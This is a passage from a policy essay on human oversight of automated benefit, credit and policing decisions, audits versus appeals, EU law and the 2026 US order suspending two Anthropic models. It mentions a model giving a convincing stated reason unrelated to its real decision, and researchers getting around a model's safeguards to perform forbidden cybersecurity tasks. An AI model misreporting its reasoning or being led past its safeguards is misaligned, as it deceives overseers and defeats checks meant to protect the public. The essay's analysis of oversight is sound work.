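This is one second-hand story, and nobody knows how many bad summaries other staff have missed. It suggests that the check worked because the social worker could compare the summary with the assessment itself. A manager who received only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it. The check also took time, since reading the original offsets some of the time the summary was meant to save.

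The interviewees also described a "liability mismatch", in which the person formally responsible for overseeing an AI system lacks the authority or ability to intervene. Many staff had no formal training in AI. Some were pasting confidential case notes into ChatGPT, which national guidance forbids, so their managers could not oversee the use of AI.

### The moral crumple zone

The person responsible for an automated decision can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". When the system fails, the person nearest to the failure takes the blame, even though she had little control over the system. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

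In the benefits office, the letter wrongly refusing a claim would name the reviewer, but not the manager who set the target of 400 cases a day or the company that built the system. Disciplining the reviewer would satisfy the demand that somebody face consequences, but the next reviewer would still have 72 seconds for each case. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, argue that a person can be accountable only if they have enough understanding, access to the evidence and the authority to decide. They add that ignorance is not always an excuse, because an organisation may have a duty to acquire the knowledge it lacks.

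Real cases are rarely so clear. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched his photograph to a shop's security video. The police chief blamed poor detective work. Green uses the case to illustrate how human oversight can shift blame from software to frontline staff. The detectives had some control, since they could have investigated further before arresting him. But they didn't choose to make unreliable matches part of police work, and blaming only them spares the officials who did.

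### What European law requires

The EU has two main rules on human involvement, and only one of them applies so far. That rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

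The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing. Europe's data protection authorities have said that a token reviewer doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated the score but a bank had refused the loan, so SCHUFA could argue that it had decided nothing. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits system may still fall under Article 22 if an official nearly always follows its score, though legislation could authorise the system.

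In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and two other laws but not the GDPR, so it left Article 22 unchanged. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed a separate bill to make it easier for companies to use the contract exception. Britain has already relaxed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most fully automated decisions that don't use sensitive data, provided that people can obtain human intervention.

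Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reverse their output and stop them. *AllotNet* (2026) explains that systems public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk. A charity's system for its own clients falls into that category only if the charity is acting for a public authority. High-risk systems also include credit scoring that can deny people a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

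These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the July changes postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that organisations using high-risk systems will also have to ensure that their overseers are competent.

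Article 14 sets no minimum time per case. An office with trained reviewers and a working override button could still give them 400 cases a day, unless a regulator or court decided that this made their oversight ineffective.

### Loosening review in stages

A regulator could reduce human review gradually, as evidence accumulates. Suppose it let an AI prescribe acne creams to patients who had not seen a doctor. A doctor would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors would review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they would check only a sample.

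The doctor could prevent a bad prescription for the first 100 patients, but from the 101st on she could only correct it afterwards. This might be a reasonable risk with an acne cream, which a patient can usually stop using if something goes wrong, but the same schedule would be much harder to defend for refusing someone's rent.

A hundred patients are also too few to rule out uncommon errors. If the AI made a serious mistake with 3% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same calculation, 500 patients without a mistake would rule out rates above about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the doctor notices every mistake. If she caught only half, the lowest rates she could rule out would double to about 6% and 1.2%. Planted errors would help here too, by showing what share she catches and therefore how far a clean record can be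 trusted.

### The case for removing the reviewer

If reviewers make a system's decisions worse, the argument for removing them is strong. A claimant gains nothing from a human check that turns correct decisions into wrong ones, and the reviewer's presence may persuade a minister that a bad system is safe. Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then reject the plan.

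The argument is convincing for errors that an agency can measure. It's weaker for cases that depend on facts outside the file, because a system can have an excellent record on the information it receives and still fail to detect that a claimant's landlord entered the wrong rent. Human review also limits how many cases an agency can process, and before Robodebt that limit had forced officials to choose their cases carefully. If officials stop deciding claims altogether, an agency may eventually employ nobody who can tell whether the system still decides them well.

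An agency can require human review for some decisions and not others. The developers of AllotNet, a model for allocating humanitarian aid, have a rule that the system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Suppose the benefits office let its system approve claims and sent every proposed refusal to a person. If 60 of the 400 claims were proposed refusals, the reviewer would have eight minutes for each instead of 72 seconds, enough for a short phone call. The office would still need to check a sample of approvals, because wrong ones would cost the state money and could hurt claimants if the office later demanded repayment.

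It would then be fair to hold the reviewer responsible for the refusals she had time to consider. The official who chose the system and can switch it off would be responsible for the automatic approvals and the system's overall error rate.

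## Can courts, legislatures and regulators keep up with automated institutions?

Courts, legislatures and regulators can keep up with automated institutions if they check whole systems, but most of their procedures deal with one decision at a time. Governments can still stop a powerful AI company, as the United States did within hours in June 2026, using a power that had few checks.

### The case that checks will last

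In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly enough for people to stay in control of it, as they did with electricity and the internet. A laboratory can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from those products. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

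Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier helped to list about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to make decisions about them. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly predicting the illness from its treatment.

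They also think organisations can design control into a system without having a person approve every decision. In their view, a person in that role usually ends up approving decisions without checking them, or the system loses out to a less safe one that has no reviewer. They prefer regular audits, monitoring that alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, strict limits on the data and tools it can reach, and actions that people can reverse. Another option is a circuit breaker, which stops a system automatically at a preset limit. Stock markets added new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. A benefits office could use one to suspend refusals if their number doubled overnight.

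### Adoption in 2026

Figures for companies mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, which AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes. Most service firms in the New York Fed's survey have adopted AI, but in a typical firm that has done so, only a small minority of workers use it. Narayanan and Kapoor found the same contrast in data from 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

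Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how quickly AI is adopted, so better models don't refute it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their 2025 follow-up, criticises people who came round to their view merely because one model, GPT-5, was disappointing. A much better test is whether institutions quickly hand over important decisions to AI. If AI agents really are making decisions across half of the United Arab Emirates' federal government by April 2028, adoption there will have taken far less time than the decades they expect.

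Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where staff can adopt AI without waiting for the organisation to change. Neither the DOGE employees who asked ChatGPT about humanities grants nor the British public-service staff who pasted case notes into it had to redesign an office first. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. American agencies have since reported hundreds of high-impact uses. Many of these may only support an official's decision, but agencies report a way to appeal for very few of them. Slow adoption gives governments time to build checks, but so far they have not used that time well.

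### A million decisions

When an agency automates its decisions, a check that worked well before can fail because there are so many decisions. Suppose a system decides a million benefit claims a year and gets 2% of them, or 20,000, wrong. If 5% of the people affected by these errors appeal, a tribunal hears 1,000 cases, and the other 19,000 errors stand even if every appeal succeeds.

Suppose auditors pick 1,000 of the million decisions at random and redo each one from the original evidence. They should find about 20 errors, far fewer than the tribunal corrects, but they would learn much more about the system.

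| | Appeals | Random audit of 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 1,000 | About 20 |
| Estimate of the overall error rate | None, because people who appeal are not typical | About 2%, give or take 0.9 points |
| Errors in the claimant's favour | Almost none, since nobody complains | As common in the sample as in the whole system |
| A rare fault that affects 100 people a year | About 5 appeals | A 10% chance of finding even one case |

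Suppose 15 of the 20 errors the auditors found occurred because the system counts some people's wages twice. The agency can infer that this fault affects roughly 15,000 people a year and search its records for them. About 750 of these people will also have appealed, but if the tribunal has 50 judges, each will see only about 15 such cases a year, scattered among many others. A judge could decide all of them correctly and never learn how common the fault is. Australia's tribunal had this problem with Robodebt.

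Appeals are still necessary, because an audit of this size would probably miss a rare fault and a person who has lost their rent money can't wait for a statistical report. AI may also lead to far more appeals by making them easier to write. If half of the people wronged appealed instead of 5%, the tribunal would have 10,000 valid cases to hear, as well as more weak ones. Without ten times as many judges or automated systems of its own, it would have much longer queues.

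An audit also achieves nothing if the agency can ignore it. Australian officials launched Robodebt despite their own evidence against the income averaging it relied on. Somebody outside the agency has to see the results and be able to stop the system.

### The "Fourth Settlement"

Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that AI could make government easier to check than it is now. Caputo thinks American government has faced a dilemma since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Governments need experts to deal with complex technology, but courts, legislators and the public can't follow what the experts do.

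Three earlier legal settlements tried to manage this problem. They came with the railways, the Depression and the growth of complex science after the Second World War. Each made agencies easier for outsiders to review, largely by requiring them to keep records, give reasons and disclose information, and these procedures accumulated. The government recently took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. Officials had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation.

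In the fourth settlement, AI would help outsiders understand decisions. A claimant who was refused could use it to find out exactly what evidence was missing. A congressional aide could use it to see how the estimated benefits of a new rule would change if officials had given less weight to future harms. Caputo concedes that no tool can make unwilling legislators supervise an agency.

The agency would keep a dossier on each important AI system, recording what the system does, who is responsible for it, how often it is wrong for different groups, and how it has changed. The agency would have to announce any update that substantially altered the results, because changing the model can have the same effect as changing the rule. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the system had passed a proper audit, but a challenger could still win by proving a specific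 flaw.

Agencies would also randomly audit their human reviewers and monitor how often those reviewers overrule the system. An official who approves cases faster than anyone could read them is not reviewing them. Caputo would also treat it as a warning sign if a reviewer never overruled the system or seemed to overrule it at random.

Court orders could also become more effective, because correcting an algorithm improves every later decision, whereas correcting one official among thousands does little for the others' clients. Past decisions are harder to deal with. If a court cancelled all million decisions in the example, the agency would have to redo the 980,000 that were correct. Caputo would often leave past decisions in force while the agency repairs the system, but accepts that a court may have to cancel them if the system has systematically refused eligible people.

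One weakness of the proposal is that a model can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its decision. Caputo suggests testing stated reasons against how the system treats similar cases. For example, if a refusal cites missing payslips, an auditor can submit the same claim with payslips and see whether the system approves it.

It is also unclear who would be independent enough to do the audits. Caputo suggests units inside each agency, inspectors general, a central office, possibly in the White House budget office, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Auditors in the executive branch may therefore depend on the president whose programme they are auditing. The GAO is safer from this pressure,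 but Caputo says it would need more technical capacity.

Caputo also says the proposal will fail unless auditing becomes cheaper relative to the systems it covers, for instance because one audit can serve millions of decisions. If the cost of auditing grows as fast as the systems' complexity, the dossier will only add paperwork.

### Secretive suppliers and dependent governments

Outsiders can't audit a system if its supplier keeps the details secret, and companies may claim that their training data and test results are trade secrets. A court can let a challenger's experts examine this material in confidence, but only after someone sues. Caputo therefore wants governments to write audit rights into their contracts, and argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights.

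Dependence on a supplier may be harder to solve, because it can make a court reluctant to use the powers it has. If the agency with a million claims had let its caseworkers go, and no rival product could read its records, a judge who switched off the faulty system would leave a million people without a decision. The Pentagon was able to drop Anthropic in 2026 partly because it had other suppliers. Caputo recommends contracts that let an agency move its data and systems elsewhere, and public development of AI for the most important functions. A government could also keep enough trained staff to handle urgent cases by hand, though it would have to pay them even in years when nothing went wrong.

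### The order to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its new model Fable 5 and a restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

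The department acted after reports that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter.

This is strong evidence that a government can still stop a leading AI company, but much weaker evidence that the government can be made to justify doing so. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the order was an unpublished letter and that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their official acts. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export-control law because it covered the mere use of a model. The law the department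 reportedly invoked exempts such decisions from most ordinary court review of agency action, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

According to the legal site Lawfare, the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, which is one reason critics suspected it was punishing Anthropic. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Speed can be essential with a dangerous model, and publishing the details of a flaw could help attackers, but neither point explains why the government couldn't publish the criteria it applied, even afterwards.

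In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute three weeks before the June order, Narayanan and Kapoor list three features that make an intervention extraordinary and so harder to justify. Such an intervention restricts something because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people other than those who would do the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The June order had all three features. Narayanan and Kapoor also explain that such orders tempt politicians because ordinary lawmaking in Washington is so slow that acting alone can look like the only way to get anything done.

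The administration has since made its power over new models more regular, but hardly more open. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework under which companies would share their most advanced models with the government before release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials finalised the framework in August without publishing it, and argues that it is voluntary only in name. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. Just Security points out that a compulsory system would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to legislate because a later president could undo any reform that rests on executive action alone.

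### Europe's powers over AI models

The European Union has taken a slower and more public route. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers: it can demand documents, examine a model, order its developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rules apply wherever the developer is based, and the Commission can fine it just for refusing to supply information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

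Companies know these rules in advance and can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, but these protections delay enforcement. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that the duties had already applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

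The EU's powers over the makers of models also take effect sooner than its powers over the institutions that use them. The Commission can already inspect the model inside a benefits system, but the AI Act's duties for the system itself don't start until December 2027. Even if the model passes every Commission test, the system can still refuse eligible people if an office gives it bad records or a bad rule.

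### Does competition wear checks away?

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and states that keep slow checks to lose to those that drop them. The more a check costs, the more likely this is. Reviewing each of a million decisions for ten minutes would take about 100 full-time staff, while auditing 1,000 of them for two hours each would take just over one. A firm under pressure from rivals has a strong reason to drop the reviewers but would save almost nothing by dropping the auditors.

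Companies can drop even cheap checks if other people pay for the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American clothing factories, meatpackers and steamboats, whose owners competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. They see the opposite pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. But a few examples aren't enough to prove that safety is profitable, and Cruise lost its licence only because a regulator already had the power to take it away.

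Car crashes are also easy to see and to blame on somebody. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media turned out differently, because researchers still disagree about how much harm its algorithms do, and competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely on them more. Wrongly refused benefits are more like social media, because many claimants never find out that the decision was wrong, and they can't take their claim to a competing benefits office. Unless someone measures the errors, a careless agency may look more efficient than a careful one.

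Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for a race between countries, because a country that regulates AI badly suffers most of the accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, which produced no race like the one for nuclear weapons. But they leave out military AI, where the pressure to act faster than an enemy is probably greatest. Their argument also doesn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues, who are concerned with economic and military strength. A country might tolerate thousands of wrong decisions at home if automation made it richer than its rivals.

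Checks can pay for themselves by preventing disasters. Robodebt had too few of them and cost far more than it was meant to save. But the government could count the savings immediately, while most of the costs came years later. A minister may therefore be reluctant to pay for a check even when it is a good investment for the country.

Predictable rules can also attract customers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of registered drones and certified pilots in the United States rose rapidly after regulators set clear rules in 2016. The June order instead weakened confidence. According to National Law Review, President Macron of France warned that American AI companies and the economies that relied on them would be hurt if America could suddenly "turn off the switch". The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone can download and run. The Japanese laboratory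 Sakana advertised its own model as free from the risk of export controls, according to Lawfare. Both companies must have been developing their models long before June, so the order can only have influenced how and when they presented them.

Some of these customers may only want a supplier whose government follows published rules. But downloading a model also gives them a copy that nobody can recall. If Z.ai's model turned out to have a dangerous fault, regulators could not remove the copies already in use by giving the company an order. They would have to find the organisations running them and deal with each one, as inspectors already do with restaurants and building sites.
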